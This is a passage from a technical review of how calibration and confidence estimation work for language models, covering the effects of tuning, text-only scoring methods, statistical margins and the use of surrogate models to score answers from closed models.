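Another possible reason is that the prompt worked poorly for base models. Müller and colleagues' prompt included three solved questions with four options each. Tao and colleagues gave no solved examples, used questions with up to ten options, and required an explanation, a letter and a number in a fixed format. They dropped responses that their software couldn't read. This probably removed more responses from base models, although there is no count for each model. Some of the gain in AUROC may therefore come from better formatting, or from comparing the models on different sets of questions.

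It is fairly well established that tuning makes token probabilities too high in several Llama and Qwen models. Whether it also makes those probabilities worse at separating right answers from wrong ones is still open. Müller and colleagues argue that a polarised model has lost any signal that distinguishes the two, but their calibration plots can't show this because, as with P(True), the bins are too wide to show the order of scores near 1. A better test would compare the AUROC of letter probabilities before and after tuning, using the same questions but a suitable prompt for each version.

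### Calibration over meanings

A model's probabilities can also be calibrated over the meanings of answers rather than over single tokens. In *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025) drew 50 responses to each question at temperature 1 and grouped them by answer. They used the share of responses that gave the most common answer as the model's confidence.

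The experiments covered models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, including Qwen, Llama and Mistral, on TriviaQA, SimpleQA, GSM8K and a set of mainly competition-level maths problems. Nearly all the base models, even those with fewer than a billion parameters, were well calibrated when they answered with a short phrase or a sentence. Many of the instruction-tuned models were overconfident.

Nakkiran and colleagues compared three versions of Mistral 7B to find out which training step was responsible. The base model and the version with supervised fine-tuning were both better calibrated than the version that had also gone through DPO, which was significantly miscalibrated. The comparison covers only one family of models, but each version adds a single known step to the previous one, which neither Müller and colleagues nor Tao and colleagues could arrange. The result doesn't conflict with the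 Mistral exception, because the tuned versions here are Zephyr models, not Mistral's own.

Nakkiran and colleagues' explanation starts from the loss that base models learn to minimise, which is the negative log-probability of the training text. Suppose that whenever a model puts 70% of its probability on one answer, that answer is right 60% of the time. Multiplying the probability of every wording of that answer by 6/7, and of everything else by 4/3, would reduce the average loss by

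0.6 × ln(6/7) + 0.4 × ln(4/3) = 0.023

Nakkiran and colleagues prove that a model is perfectly calibrated over meanings if and only if no adjustment of this kind can reduce its loss. They assume that training finds any such adjustment that is easy to learn. Such an adjustment is easy to learn only if the model can predict, before writing its first word, how likely it is to give each answer.

They tested this condition by training a small add-on to each of several Qwen2.5 base models to predict, from the question alone, the distribution of the model's own answers to GSM8K problems. Models were better calibrated where the add-on succeeded. The experiment supports the explanation, but the steps between easy learning and calibration are only partly proved.

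Supervised fine-tuning uses the same kind of loss as the original training, so the theory still gives a reason to expect calibration. Training on rewards or preferences does not. Take a question type with two possible answers, where the first is right 60% of the time. If a right answer earns 1 and a wrong one earns 0, a model that gives the first answer with probability q earns, on average,

0.6q + 0.4(1 − q) = 0.4 + 0.2q

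The expected reward for being right is highest at q = 1, where the model always gives its best guess, while the log loss is lowest at q = 0.6. Developers usually limit how far tuning can move the model from its starting point, so it may stop short of q = 1. The theory doesn't rule out good calibration after such training.

Cao and colleagues found a related change in longer text. Instruction tuning lowered the entropy of generated text, which was too high in base models, and made it too low in the largest models. The tuned models also assigned less probability to human-written text.

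Written reasoning affected calibration separately from tuning. On maths problems, even base models became poorly calibrated and underconfident when they reasoned before answering. On GSM8K, the most common answer was nearly always right, even when many of the model's 50 solutions disagreed with it. This fits the theory, because a model usually can't predict its answer to a hard problem before working through it.

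The difference in scoring may help explain why Müller and colleagues nevertheless found good calibration for answer agreement on long solutions. If six of ten solutions to every question agree on the right answer and the other four agree on a wrong one, Nakkiran and colleagues record only the majority answer, with a confidence of 0.6 and an accuracy of 100%, which is underconfident. Müller and colleagues score all ten solutions, so they also record the wrong answer, with a confidence of about 0.4 and an accuracy of zero. Their correlation measure is then high because accuracy rises with confidence, even though neither confidence level matches the accuracy at that level.

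### What rescaling can repair

Poor calibration is often a smaller problem than poor ranking. For the 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, instruction tuning raised the ECE of token probability from 0.253 to 0.269 but raised AUROC from 0.558 to 0.733. A recalibration function fitted to enough answers graded for correctness on similar questions could remove most of the calibration error in either version, but it could not raise the base model's AUROC if it kept the answers in the same order.

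*Temperature scaling* is a common conversion that divides all the logits by a constant, T, chosen on marked answers. With T = 5, a lead of 10 becomes a lead of 2, and the probability falls from 0.9999 to 0.71. A lead of 5 becomes a lead of 1, and the probability falls from 0.98 to 0.48. The two probabilities were close and are now far apart, which helps if larger leads go with right answers. Müller and colleagues expect differences between such large leads to be mostly noise, though they don't report a test of this. If they are right, temperature scaling would only spread out the noise.

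*Unlocking the Pre-Trained Model as a Dual-Alignment Calibrator for Post-Trained LLMs* (2026) proposes using the base model to correct the tuned model's confidence without changing the tuned model's parameters. This requires access to both models, which users of closed models rarely have.

Models with extreme raw confidence can still be well calibrated after a fitted conversion of that confidence. In *Rational Tuning of LLM Cascades via Probabilistic Modeling* (2025), GPT-4o mini's raw confidence was exactly 1.0 on 45.7% of MMLU questions, and GPT-4o's was on 22.7%. After the conversion, average ECE across the models tested was below 5% on most benchmarks, and GPT-4o's ECE never exceeded 4.8%.

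But ties at exactly 1.0 limit how well confidence can rank answers. Out of 1,000 MMLU questions, GPT-4o mini would give 457 a raw confidence of 1.0. If 434 of those answers were right, a conversion could correctly lower the confidence of all 457 to 0.95, but it could not rank the right answers above the 23 wrong ones.

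## Methods that see only a closed model's text

Temperature scaling and similar conversions require token probabilities, but many companies return only text. In *A Systematic Evaluation of Black-Box Uncertainty Estimation Methods for Large Language Models*, Wang and Zhang (2026) compared 24 scores that need only text on two Qwen3 models with 4 and 30 billion parameters, DeepSeek-V3.2 and GPT-5-mini. Only GPT-5-mini is closed, but they treated all four models as closed.

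Each model answered 500 questions from each of four datasets. TriviaQA, HotpotQA and CoQA require open-ended answers, which GPT-5.1 graded against a reference. TruthfulQA was multiple-choice, so software could check the chosen option. The models normally reasoned before answering, and methods that compare samples used five responses generated at temperature 1. Another 50 questions per dataset were used to tune the methods and convert scores to a 0-to-1 scale.

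The table gives the best and worst method in each category by AUROC, averaged over the 12 combinations of model and open-answer dataset.

| Category | Method | AUROC | ECE | Brier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence, one response | VPD | 0.771 | 0.141 | 0.169 |
| | Hedging phrases | 0.698 | 0.254 | 0.252 |
| Stated confidence, five responses | VPD | 0.825 | 0.086 | 0.127 |
| | Hedging phrases | 0.790 | 0.146 | 0.158 |
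| Sampling-based | SelfCheckGPT | 0.783 | 0.151 | 0.160 |
| | Inv-Entropy | 0.756 | 0.120 | 0.159 |
| Comparison of written reasoning | PathWeight | 0.760 | 0.188 | 0.184 |
| | CoTA | 0.698 | 0.283 | 0.268 |
| Multi-agent | Collab | 0.787 | 0.161 | 0.176 |
| | ArgLLMs | 0.721 | 0.198 | 0.200 |
| Hybrid | SteerConf | 0.826 | 0.162 | 0.153 |
| | BSDetector | 0.776 | 0.173 | 0.172 |

SelfCheckGPT measures how strongly the samples contradict the answer. Inv-Entropy rewords the question and checks whether similar wordings lead to similar answers. Of the 11 sampling-based methods, Inv-Entropy is the worst at ranking answers but has the lowest ECE. The low ECE is weak evidence about the method itself, because it depends on a conversion of scores to probabilities that was tuned on 50 questions.

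CoTA measures how many reasoning steps recur across samples. Wang and Zhang suggest this is too strict, since two solutions can reach the same answer by different steps. PathWeight merges equivalent steps into a graph and adds up the support for each answer, which recovers some of the loss.

Most sampling-based scores that use an NLI model did slightly better than those that compare embeddings. DegMat had an AUROC of 0.782, compared with 0.765 for average embedding similarity. Two answers that differ only in a date can have very similar embeddings, while an NLI model may detect the contradiction.

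### Asking for several candidates

The plain prompt for stated confidence asks the model for its reasoning, one answer and one number for its confidence. *TopK* asks for K candidate answers with a confidence for each, and Wang and Zhang set K to 2. *VPD* (verbalised probability distribution) asks for several candidates plus "None of the above", with probabilities that add up to 1.

With one response per question, the AUROC was 0.722 for the plain prompt, 0.746 for TopK and 0.771 for VPD. VPD did better than the plain prompt in 11 of the 12 combinations. All three prompts had an average accuracy between 69% and 70%, so the improvement came from the confidence scores rather than better answers.

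Suppose a model has one plausible answer to question A and three to question B. With the plain prompt, it may state a confidence of 0.9 for both, which doesn't distinguish the two questions. With VPD, it might still give 0.9 to its top answer for A, but give the three answers for B 0.45, 0.30 and 0.15, with 0.10 for "None of the above". The model now has the rival answers in its context when it generates the numbers, and because the numbers must sum to 1, a plausible rival lowers the confidence in the top answer. TopK has no fixed total, so a model could still give 0.9 to one candidate and 0.8 to another.

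The "none of the above" option allows for every candidate being wrong, which should matter most on hard questions. Qwen3-4B got only about a quarter of the HotpotQA questions right, and its ECE on them was 0.64 with the plain prompt, 0.59 with TopK and 0.20 with VPD. Wang and Zhang also credit the comparison of candidates and the extra option for the gain, but they didn't test VPD without the option or without the fixed total, and either one could account for most of it.

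LM-Polygraph found that sampling-based scores performed slightly better on GPT-4o-mini than the best prompt asking the model to state its confidence. Wang and Zhang's results suggest that the outcome of such a comparison depends heavily on which prompts it includes.

### Averaging stated confidence over samples

For the five-response versions, Wang and Zhang grouped the responses by meaning, averaged the stated confidence for each group and chose the group with the highest average. Responses outside a group apparently count as zero in its average, since averaging only within the group could hardly have lowered Qwen3-4B's average confidence on HotpotQA from 0.91 with one response to 0.60 with five. Both figures are estimated, as before, by adding ECE to accuracy, which assumes the model is overconfident.

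On this reading,

group confidence = (share of responses in the group) × (mean stated confidence within it)

If a model answers "1912" three times and "1915" twice, each time with a stated confidence of 0.9, averaging over all five responses gives 1912 a score of 0.54 and 1915 a score of 0.36. Both scores are below 0.9 because the samples disagree. Averaging therefore smooths out random variation in the stated confidences and also adds the information that answer agreement uses.

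The results fit this explanation. Averaging raised AUROC in 45 of the 48 combinations of prompt, model and dataset, and it helped the weakest prompts most. AUROC rose from 0.722 to 0.808 for the plain prompt and from 0.698 to 0.790 for hedging phrases, compared with a rise from 0.771 to 0.825 for VPD.

The stated numbers probably still contribute, because the averaged plain prompt did better than every purely sampling-based method. Part of that lead could come from which answer each method scores. The averaged methods score the answer they select from the five samples, while most sampling-based methods score a separate low-temperature answer, which may disagree with most of the samples. SelfCheckGPT compares that separate answer directly with the samples, so a mismatch should hurt it less, but it reached only 0.783.

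Averaging can worsen calibration when a model is nearly always right. GPT-5-mini answered about 95% of the CoQA questions correctly, but averaging raised its ECE with the plain prompt from 0.01 to 0.11 because a few stray samples pulled its confidence below its accuracy.

When Wang and Zhang increased the number of samples on Qwen3-4B, AUROC generally rose for sampling-based scores but fluctuated without a steady gain for averaged stated confidence. Using five samples, rather than the ten or twenty used in other studies, may therefore put sampling-based scores at a disadvantage.

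### Several agents and their cost

*Collab* and *ArgLLMs* give the model several roles. In Collab, five agents with different assigned skills each propose an answer and a confidence. Five general agents then discuss the proposals, and the final confidence is the average confidence of those that support the most common answer. This takes at least ten calls, twice as many as averaging stated confidence over five responses.

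Collab's extra calls gave no improvement over averaging five plain responses. Its AUROC was 0.787, compared with 0.808 for the five averaged responses and 0.722 for a single one. Its accuracy was 68.7%, compared with 70.5% for the averaged responses. Wang and Zhang suspect that agents with a minority answer switch too easily, so discussion strengthens a wrong consensus. They rate each method's computation only as low, medium or high and don't count tokens, so the exact amount Collab used is unknown.

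ArgLLMs generates arguments for and against an answer and asks the model how plausible each one is. For a set of arguments with strengths ρ, the combined strength is

1 − (1 − ρ₁) × (1 − ρ₂) × …

The method subtracts the combined strength of the attacking arguments from that of the supporting ones. A positive difference d raises the answer's confidence c to c + d(1 − c), and a negative one lowers it to c + dc. If c is 0.8, a supporting argument of strength 0.7 and an attacking one of strength 0.9 lower it to 0.64.

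When the model rates both arguments at 0.9, d is zero and the confidence stays at 0.8, so overconfident ratings can leave the exchange with no effect. ArgLLMs had an AUROC of 0.721, practically the same as that of one plain response. Wang and Zhang add that the arguments sometimes concern secondary points instead of the evidence that decides the question.

The two best hybrid methods, SteerConf and DiNCo, did better. SteerConf prompts the model to be cautious to varying degrees and combines the stated confidences with their stability and the agreement between answers. DiNCo, which discounts an answer's confidence when competing answers also receive high confidence, reached an AUROC of 0.817 and had the lowest ECE of the three hybrids, at 0.127. But averaged VPD matched SteerConf's AUROC and had a lower ECE and Brier score than both SteerConf and DiNCo.

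### When the options are known

The order changed on TruthfulQA. This table averages over the four models.

| Method | AUROC | ECE | Brier |
|---|---|---|---|
| T3 | 0.858 | 0.134 | 0.168 |
| UF | 0.856 | 0.120 | 0.138 |
| TopK, five responses | 0.848 | 0.106 | 0.157 |
| VPD, five responses | 0.844 | 0.060 | 0.129 |
| ArgLLMs | 0.772 | 0.139 | 0.173 |
| SteerConf | 0.765 | 0.099 | 0.156 |
| Plain prompt, one response | 0.758 | 0.173 | 0.197 |
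| Hedging phrases, one response | 0.746 | 0.199 | 0.213 |
| Collab | 0.734 | 0.096 | 0.159 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.692 | 0.166 | 0.185 |
| CoTA | 0.502 | 0.165 | 0.230 |

T3 has the model write an explanation in favour of every option, then puts all the explanations into one prompt and asks for candidate answers with probabilities. UF replaces the text of an option the model chose with "all other options are wrong", tests whether the model still selects that option, and combines the result with the disagreement between samples. Both methods were designed for multiple choice and, like TopK and VPD, make the model consider the alternatives.

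With DeepSeek-V3.2, T3's accuracy was 66%, compared with 78% for the ordinary low-temperature answer. AUROC does not measure this drop, and T3's better error detection is little use if it also produces many more errors.

Semantic entropy did worse than a single stated confidence. One likely reason is that all five samples can contain the misconceptions TruthfulQA tests for. Entropy computed from counts of five one-letter answers can also take only seven values, which produces many ties. LM-Polygraph's multiple-choice results for GPT-4o-mini showed the same pattern, but semantic entropy was the only purely sampling-based method in that part of the benchmark, so the result may not apply to other sampling-based methods.

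### Differences between the models

These AUROC values are averages over the three open-answer datasets.

| Method | Qwen3-4B | Qwen3-30B | DeepSeek-V3.2 | GPT-5-mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain prompt, one response | 0.73 | 0.67 | 0.73 | 0.77 |
| VPD, one response | 0.77 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.82 |
| VPD, five responses | 0.83 | 0.83 | 0.84 | 0.81 |
| DegMat | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.79 | 0.75 |
| SteerConf | 0.85 | 0.85 | 0.82 | 0.79 |

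On GPT-5-mini, the only closed model in the comparison, VPD with one response did better than every sampling-based method with five. The best of those methods, SPUQ, which rewords the question between samples, scored 0.77. Wang and Zhang suggest that GPT-5-mini varies its wording more from sample to sample, which would weaken any method that relies on similarity between texts, but they didn't measure this variation.

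SteerConf's lead comes from the two Qwen3 models. It was poorly calibrated on GPT-5-mini, with an ECE of 0.44 on CoQA despite 96% accuracy, which implies an average confidence of only about 0.52. Wang and Zhang attribute this to the most cautious prompt, to which GPT-5-mini seems to overreact.

### What 500 questions can distinguish

Wang and Zhang give no margins of error, but a standard approximation gives rough ones. The margin depends mainly on the number of right or wrong answers, whichever is smaller, and there are usually fewer wrong ones. DeepSeek-V3.2 got about 220 of 500 HotpotQA questions wrong, so an AUROC of 0.80 has a 95% margin of about ±0.04. GPT-5-mini got only about 25 CoQA questions wrong, so the margin for an AUROC of 0.75 is about ±0.11. Sampling error could explain why averaging appeared to lower VPD's AUROC from 0.80 to 0.73 in that one combination of model and dataset.

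Averages over all 12 combinations are more stable, with a margin of about ±0.02 if the errors are independent. The margin for the difference between two methods is similar if their errors have a correlation of 0.5. Both margins are somewhat too small if all four models answered the same questions, because an unusual set of questions would affect them all.

By this standard, SteerConf and averaged VPD are tied, and so are Collab and SelfCheckGPT. Averaged VPD's 0.04 lead over SelfCheckGPT is probably real for these models and datasets. The 0.01 difference between T3 and averaged TopK on TruthfulQA is too small to be meaningful.

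Small samples can be nearly useless for measuring calibration. In *UBENCH*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) tested methods for eliciting confidence on three random draws of 100 questions each. For one method on GPT-3.5, the expected calibration error (ECE) on a test of common sense averaged 0.44, with a spread of ±0.20 between draws.

The comparison covers only four models, and adding more questions would not make up for that. Averaged VPD led DegMat by 0.03 on the Qwen3 models and by up to 0.06 on GPT-5-mini, and the lead on a fifth model could fall outside that range.

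### Two methods in their own papers and in an independent test

Researchers who propose a method usually report that it beats the alternatives. Wang and Zhang's benchmark included two such methods, both of which replace semantic entropy's fixed groups with degrees of similarity.

Nikitin, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Kernel Language Entropy*, start from a matrix S of support between samples. Entailment counts fully, a neutral relation counts half and a contradiction counts zero. They treat the samples as points in a network and compute how heat would spread along the links in a time t:

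K = exp(−tL), where L = D − S

D is the diagonal matrix of the row sums of S. After rescaling K so that its eigenvalues λ add up to 1, the score is −Σ λ ln λ. For two samples, with t = 1 and S scaled from 0 to 1, the score is 0.69 if the samples contradict each other, 0.58 if they are neutral and 0.37 if each entails the other. Semantic entropy is 0.69 in the first two cases and zero in the third.

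*Nearest-neighbour entropy*, which Nguyen, Payani and Mirzasoleiman (2025) introduced in *Beyond Semantic Entropy*, uses the similarities directly:

score = −(1/K) Σᵢ ln Σⱼ exp(sᵢⱼ / τ)

Here K is the number of samples and τ is a constant. The exponential gives the closest samples the most weight, so one odd sample affects the score less than it would a plain average. When τ is large, the score behaves much like DegMat.

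The table gives differences in mean AUROC between black-box versions of the methods. Nikitin and colleagues' column covers five datasets and the two large models for which they list full results, Llama 2 70B and Falcon 40B. Nguyen and colleagues' column covers five datasets and six models with 2 to 13 billion parameters.

| Comparison | Nikitin and colleagues | Nguyen and colleagues | Wang and Zhang |
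|---|---|---|---|
| Kernel language entropy minus semantic entropy | +0.065 | −0.010 | +0.020 |
| Nearest-neighbour entropy minus semantic entropy | Not tested | +0.025 | +0.020 |
| Nearest-neighbour minus kernel language entropy | Not tested | +0.035 | 0.000 |
| Nearest-neighbour entropy minus DegMat | Not tested | +0.027 | −0.001 |

In the independent test, both methods beat semantic entropy in 11 of the 12 combinations. The average gain is about the smallest the samples can detect, but chance is a less likely explanation because the gain was so consistent. Nearest-neighbour entropy did not repeat its lead over its newer rivals. It beat kernel language entropy in six of the 12 combinations, and both performed about as well as DegMat, an older and simpler method that Nikitin and colleagues had not included among their baselines.

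The set-ups differ too much to conclude that either paper exaggerated its results. Both papers used ten samples, while Wang and Zhang's independent test used five. With fewer samples, semantic entropy can take fewer values, which should favor the finer-grained methods, but those methods also have fewer pairs to compare. TriviaQA is the only dataset in the independent test that also appeared in the two papers' question-answering tests. On TriviaQA, Nikitin and colleagues reported a gain of 0.07 for Llama 2 and 0.01 for Falcon, a range that includes Wang and Zhang's average of 0.015.

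The implementations also differed. Wang and Zhang filled the support matrix with the NLI model's probabilities, whereas Nikitin and colleagues used only its most likely label and found this version the best overall. For nearest-neighbour entropy, Wang and Zhang measured similarity by entailment, while Nguyen and colleagues used ROUGE-L. ROUGE-L generally worked better than entailment in Nguyen and colleagues' own tests on summaries and translations, so Wang and Zhang's independent test may understate how well the method can perform.

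Nguyen and colleagues' gain may come partly from how they marked answers. They required a word-overlap F1 of at least 0.5, which tends to mark wordy answers wrong. Wordy samples also tend to overlap less with one another, so the method's score and the marking could share a bias towards short answers. But this bias alone can't explain the whole gain, because a simpler method in the same tests, which averages ROUGE-L over pairs of samples, did no better than semantic entropy on any of the six models.

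## Using a second model to score a closed one

A company may return only its model's text, but anyone can run an open model on the same questions and see that model's token probabilities. A *surrogate model* is a second model that helps score the first model's answers. The score can use the surrogate's token probabilities or compare the surrogate's own answer with the first model's. Wang and Zhang wrote in 2026 that many mainstream commercial models still came without token probabilities.

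### Confidence from Llama 2 for answers from GPT-4

In *Llamas Know What GPTs Don't Show*, Shrivastava, Liang and Kumar (2023) took answers from three closed models and confidence scores for those answers from the open base model Llama 2 70B. They used up to 250 questions from each of 12 multiple-choice datasets: TruthfulQA, CommonsenseQA, OpenbookQA, MedQA (medical licensing questions) and eight MMLU subjects.

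The confidence score is the probability that Llama 2 gives to its own choice, even when the closed model chose something else. If GPT-4 answers B and Llama 2 chooses C with probability 0.8, GPT-4's answer gets a confidence of 0.8. The score therefore measures how easy the question is for Llama 2 and does not depend on GPT-4's answer.

The table gives AUROC averaged over the 12 datasets. The last column uses a weighted average of the two scores.

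| Model that answers | Accuracy | Stated confidence | Llama 2's probability | Both, mixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 58.1% | 0.51 | 0.71 | 0.71 |
| Claude v1.3 | 65.5% | 0.64 | 0.67 | 0.69 |
| GPT-4 | 73.5% | 0.65 | 0.66 | 0.70 |

For GPT-4, the surrogate's probability alone was hardly better than stated confidence, and a mixture of the two beat both. Shrivastava and colleagues seem to have chosen the mixing weight on the same datasets they report, but this matters little, because a weight of only 0.001 on Llama 2's probability already gave an AUROC of 0.69. A weight that small only breaks ties between questions with the same stated confidence. There were many such ties, because GPT-4 stated a confidence of 0.9 on half the questions and used only eight different values in all.

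Whether the mixture beats repeated sampling depends on the measure. Shrivastava and colleagues emphasise the area under the accuracy-rejection curve, where the mixture scored 83.4 and a method that samples GPT-4's stated confidence five times scored 82.8. The sampling method had the higher AUROC, at 0.72 against 0.70. Adding Llama 2's probability to the five samples raised AUROC to 0.74, so the surrogate contributed information that the samples lacked.

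Llama 2's probabilities were also poorly calibrated for GPT-4's answers. Their average ECE was 0.24, compared with 0.16 for stated confidence and 0.12 for the mixture, probably in part because they reflect Llama 2's own, lower accuracy. On OpenbookQA, where GPT-4 was right 94% of the time, their ECE was 0.37.

### Whether the two models find the same questions hard

Shrivastava and colleagues explain the result by noting that models tend to fail on the same questions, so a weak model can flag a hard question even if it can't answer it. GPT-4's correctness had a correlation of 0.39 with Llama 2 70B's and 0.19 with the smaller Llama 2 13B's. At these models' average accuracies, the 0.39 correlation means that GPT-4 is right on about 88% of the questions Llama 2 70B gets right and 53% of those it gets wrong. For Llama 2 13B, the figures are 82% and 66%.

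If this explanation is correct, the surrogate should do worse on datasets where GPT-4 can answer many questions that Llama 2 can't. We can check this against the results for individual datasets. The last three columns of the table give AUROC.

| Dataset | Accuracy, Llama 2 | Accuracy, GPT-4 | Llama 2's probability on its own answers | Llama 2's probability on GPT-4's answers | GPT-4's stated confidence |
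|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA | 52% | 84% | 0.745 | Under 0.55 | 0.665 |
| Econometrics | 39% | 60% | 0.622 | 0.578 | 0.551 |
| Business ethics | 59% | 76% | 0.868 | 0.617 | 0.720 |
| OpenbookQA | 81% | 94% | 0.777 | 0.683 | 0.656 |
| Law | 57% | 66% | 0.733 | 0.619 | 0.591 |
| Computer security | 75% | 80% | 0.775 | 0.779 | 0.750 |

Llama 2's probabilities ranked GPT-4's answers as well as they ranked Llama 2's own on computer security, where the two models were almost equally accurate. On TruthfulQA, where GPT-4 was 31 percentage points more accurate, they were close to useless for ranking GPT-4's answers. Over all 12 datasets, the correlation between GPT-4's lead in accuracy and the AUROC of Llama 2's probabilities on GPT-4's answers is about −0.8. This trend is better evidence than the result on any one dataset, because some of the MMLU subjects have only about 100 questions,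 which gives a single AUROC a margin of error of roughly ±0.13.

The three closed models show the same pattern. As their accuracy rises from 58% to 74%, the surrogate's AUROC falls from 0.71 to 0.66, while the AUROC of stated confidence rises. All three models date from 2023. For a newer closed model, an old surrogate like Llama 2 would probably add very little, and a newer surrogate would help only if it had improved as much as the closed models.

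### Scoring text the surrogate did not write

A surrogate can also assign a probability to each token of the closed model's answer. Vashurin and colleagues object to this practice, citing the evaluation of SelfCheckGPT, in which Manakul and colleagues had people mark texts from one model and then computed token probabilities for those texts with another. Vashurin and colleagues consider the resulting measurements biased because the second model would have written something different.

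The objection is sound if the aim is to measure how well sequence likelihood works on a model's own answers, but a surrogate's probabilities may still detect another model's mistakes. The objection also doesn't apply to Shrivastava and colleagues' method, because Llama 2 scored only the answer it chose itself.

Gorbett and Jana (2026), in *Cross-Model Disagreement as a Label-Free Correctness Signal*, tested whether such probabilities can be used to detect mistakes. Their main score, *cross-model perplexity*, is the answer's perplexity under the surrogate. *Cross-model entropy* is the surrogate's mean token entropy over the same answer. Both need one pass through the surrogate, which generates no text. The seven models were open and had at most 8 billion parameters, and the surrogate was always at least as accurate as the model it scored.

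On MMLU, cross-model perplexity had a mean AUROC of 0.73, compared with 0.61 for the answering model's own perplexity and 0.60 for its own token entropy. On GSM8K the three values were 0.62, 0.53 and 0.58. But on TriviaQA without a supporting text, the model's own entropy did best, at 0.78 against 0.75 for cross-model perplexity. In their summary, Gorbett and Jana claim an improvement on every benchmark, which their TriviaQA result contradicts.

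These results partly support the objection. An MMLU answer is a single letter, so the two models can't word it differently. Suppose the right answer to an open question is 1912, and the model writes "In 1912". If the surrogate gives "In" a probability of 0.05 and then "1912" a probability of 0.9, the perplexity is 4.7. A wrong answer that reads just "1915", with a probability of 0.25, has a perplexity of 4.0 and so looks more reliable. Gorbett and Jana acknowledge this weakness and consider cross-model entropy less sensitive to it.

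Cross-model perplexity also worked better on TriviaQA when the surrogate was much more accurate than the answering model, with an AUROC of 0.78, compared with 0.59 when the gap was small. MMLU showed no such trend. In the worst case, Qwen2.5 7B scored Mistral 7B's TriviaQA answers with an AUROC of 0.42, while Mistral's own entropy reached 0.85. Gorbett and Jana attribute this to gaps in knowledge that the two models share. But Mistral's own perplexity, which doesn't depend on the surrogate, had an AUROC of only 0.30 on those answers, so their form probably played a part.

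*Probability is Not Enough* (2026) proposes counting the tokens at which the predictions of two surrogates from the same family diverge strongly. An unusual wording may be about equally improbable under both and would then add little to the count. The method assumes that the link between this count and correctness is stable across pairs of models.

### Comparing the two models' answers

Another way to avoid the problem of wording is to have the surrogate write its own answer and compare the meanings of the two answers. Gorbett and Jana also tested a simple version that checks whether the two models' answers match as text. The table gives mean AUROC for pairs in which the surrogate's accuracy was more than 5 percentage points higher than the other model's.

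| Score | MMLU | TriviaQA with text | TriviaQA without text | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-model perplexity | 0.75 | 0.68 | 0.76 | 0.62 |
| Cross-model entropy | 0.63 | 0.76 | 0.74 | 0.62 |
| Match with the surrogate's answer | 0.76 | 0.78 | 0.79 | 0.90 |
| Semantic entropy, ten samples from the answering model | 0.61 | 0.75 | 0.80 | 0.73 |

Matching answers beat both probability scores on all four tests, though by very little on MMLU. The 0.90 on GSM8K is less useful than it looks because, in one of the pairs, the surrogate solved 90% of the problems and the answering model solved 37%. Anyone with access to both would do better to use the surrogate's answer.

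The AUROC of a plain match or mismatch depends on two shares:

AUROC = ½ + ½ × (share of right answers the surrogate repeats − share of wrong answers it repeats)

A surrogate that repeats 60% of the closed model's right answers and 4% of its wrong ones gives 0.78. A much weaker surrogate that repeats 30% and 6% still gives 0.62, but a strong one that shares the closed model's misconceptions, and repeats 60% of the right answers and 50% of the wrong ones, gives only 0.55. Agreement is therefore less useful when both models give the same wrong answers, although shared errors can help when the score is the surrogate's confidence. Llama 2's confidence was useful for GPT-4 because the same questions were hard for both models.

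Xue, Greenewald and colleagues (2025), in *Verify when Uncertain*, compare samples instead of single answers. They draw ten answers from each model, compute DegMat on the first model's answers, and add a second score that brings in the surrogate's:

cross-distance = 1 − average entailment between the first model's answers and the surrogate's

Suppose a model answers "1912" in all ten samples. DegMat is then zero whether or not the year is right. But if the surrogate answers "1912" four times and "1915" six times, the cross-distance is 0.6, which marks the question as doubtful. *SAC3* (2023) had already used a second model's answers in this way, together with reworded questions.

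Xue and colleagues added a second model because they found that scores based on one model's samples had little room to improve. They trained a neural network on all the pairwise similarities between a model's own samples to estimate the best AUROC that any formula could achieve with them. The best existing formulas, including DegMat, came close to that estimate. Adding the second model's answers clearly raised the estimate, and a weighted average of DegMat and the cross-distance nearly reached the higher estimate.

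### Disagreement among several models

*MUSE*, which Kruse, Afshar and colleagues (2025), in *Simple Yet Effective*, developed, extends the idea to a group of models. An earlier version of the paper, *An Information-Theoretic Perspective on Multi-LLM Uncertainty Estimation* (2025), gives the reasoning: differences in training should lead models to make complementary predictions, so combining a subset of them should give more reliable uncertainty estimates than one model can. MUSE measures how far the models differ with the *Jensen–Shannon divergence*, which for equally weighted models is

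JSD = entropy of the averaged distribution − average entropy of the separate distributions

Suppose two models each assign probabilities to two answers. If one assigns 0.9 and 0.1 and the other assigns 0.1 and 0.9, the averaged distribution is even, its entropy is 0.69, and the JSD is 0.37. If both assign 0.5 and 0.5, the averaged entropy is still 0.69, but the JSD is zero because their distributions are identical. The JSD separates disagreement between models from uncertainty within each one. *CoE* (2026) similarly combines the models' average semantic entropy with a term for the distance between them.

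The JSD is also zero if both models give 0.9 to the same wrong answer. For this reason, *CUSP* (2026), which applies the measure to models that process images and text, warns that low disagreement does not imply correctness. Adding more models may not solve the problem. *Don't Always Pick the Highest-Performing Model* reports that models are strongly correlated in practice, and derives a minimum error rate for a group of models with correlated errors.

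### Weaker surrogates and their cost

A surrogate for one of the best closed models will usually be weaker than the model it scores. Xue and colleagues tested that case, which Gorbett and Jana did not, using open models in both roles. They formed 20 ordered pairs from five models, the strongest being Llama 3 70B, and used questions from SQuAD, TriviaQA and Natural Questions.

The procedure uses the surrogate only for doubtful cases. It accepts an answer if DegMat is low, rejects it if DegMat is high, and uses the cross-distance for everything in between. The thresholds come from 400 marked questions, so the method needs labelled data. When the surrogate was the stronger model, AUROC kept rising as the procedure used it more often. With a weaker surrogate (Llama 2 13B for Llama 3 70B), AUROC rose at first and then fell, but its peak was still higher than without a surrogate.

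Xue and colleagues estimate the extra computation, relative to sampling the first model alone, as

extra cost = share of questions sent to the surrogate × (surrogate's parameters ÷ first model's parameters)

If a 70-billion-parameter surrogate answers every question put to a 7-billion-parameter model, it adds ten times the compute the original model uses. Mixtral 8x7B performed well for the compute it used because it activates only 12.9 billion of its 46.7 billion parameters for each token.

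With Llama 3 70B as the surrogate, the largest gain in AUROC was about 0.10 on SQuAD and TriviaQA and 0.07 on Natural Questions. Reaching 70% of the gain required surrogate answers for 40% to 49% of the questions, and reaching 95% required them for 72% to 87%. These shares are larger than Xue and colleagues suggest when they write that a small number of checks brings most of the improvement.

These savings matter much less for a weak surrogate. A 13-billion-parameter surrogate that answers every question adds 19% to the computation needed to draw ten samples from a 70-billion-parameter model. Most of the computation goes into the larger model's samples. Shrivastava and colleagues' method doesn't need those samples because it mixes one stated confidence with one surrogate probability.

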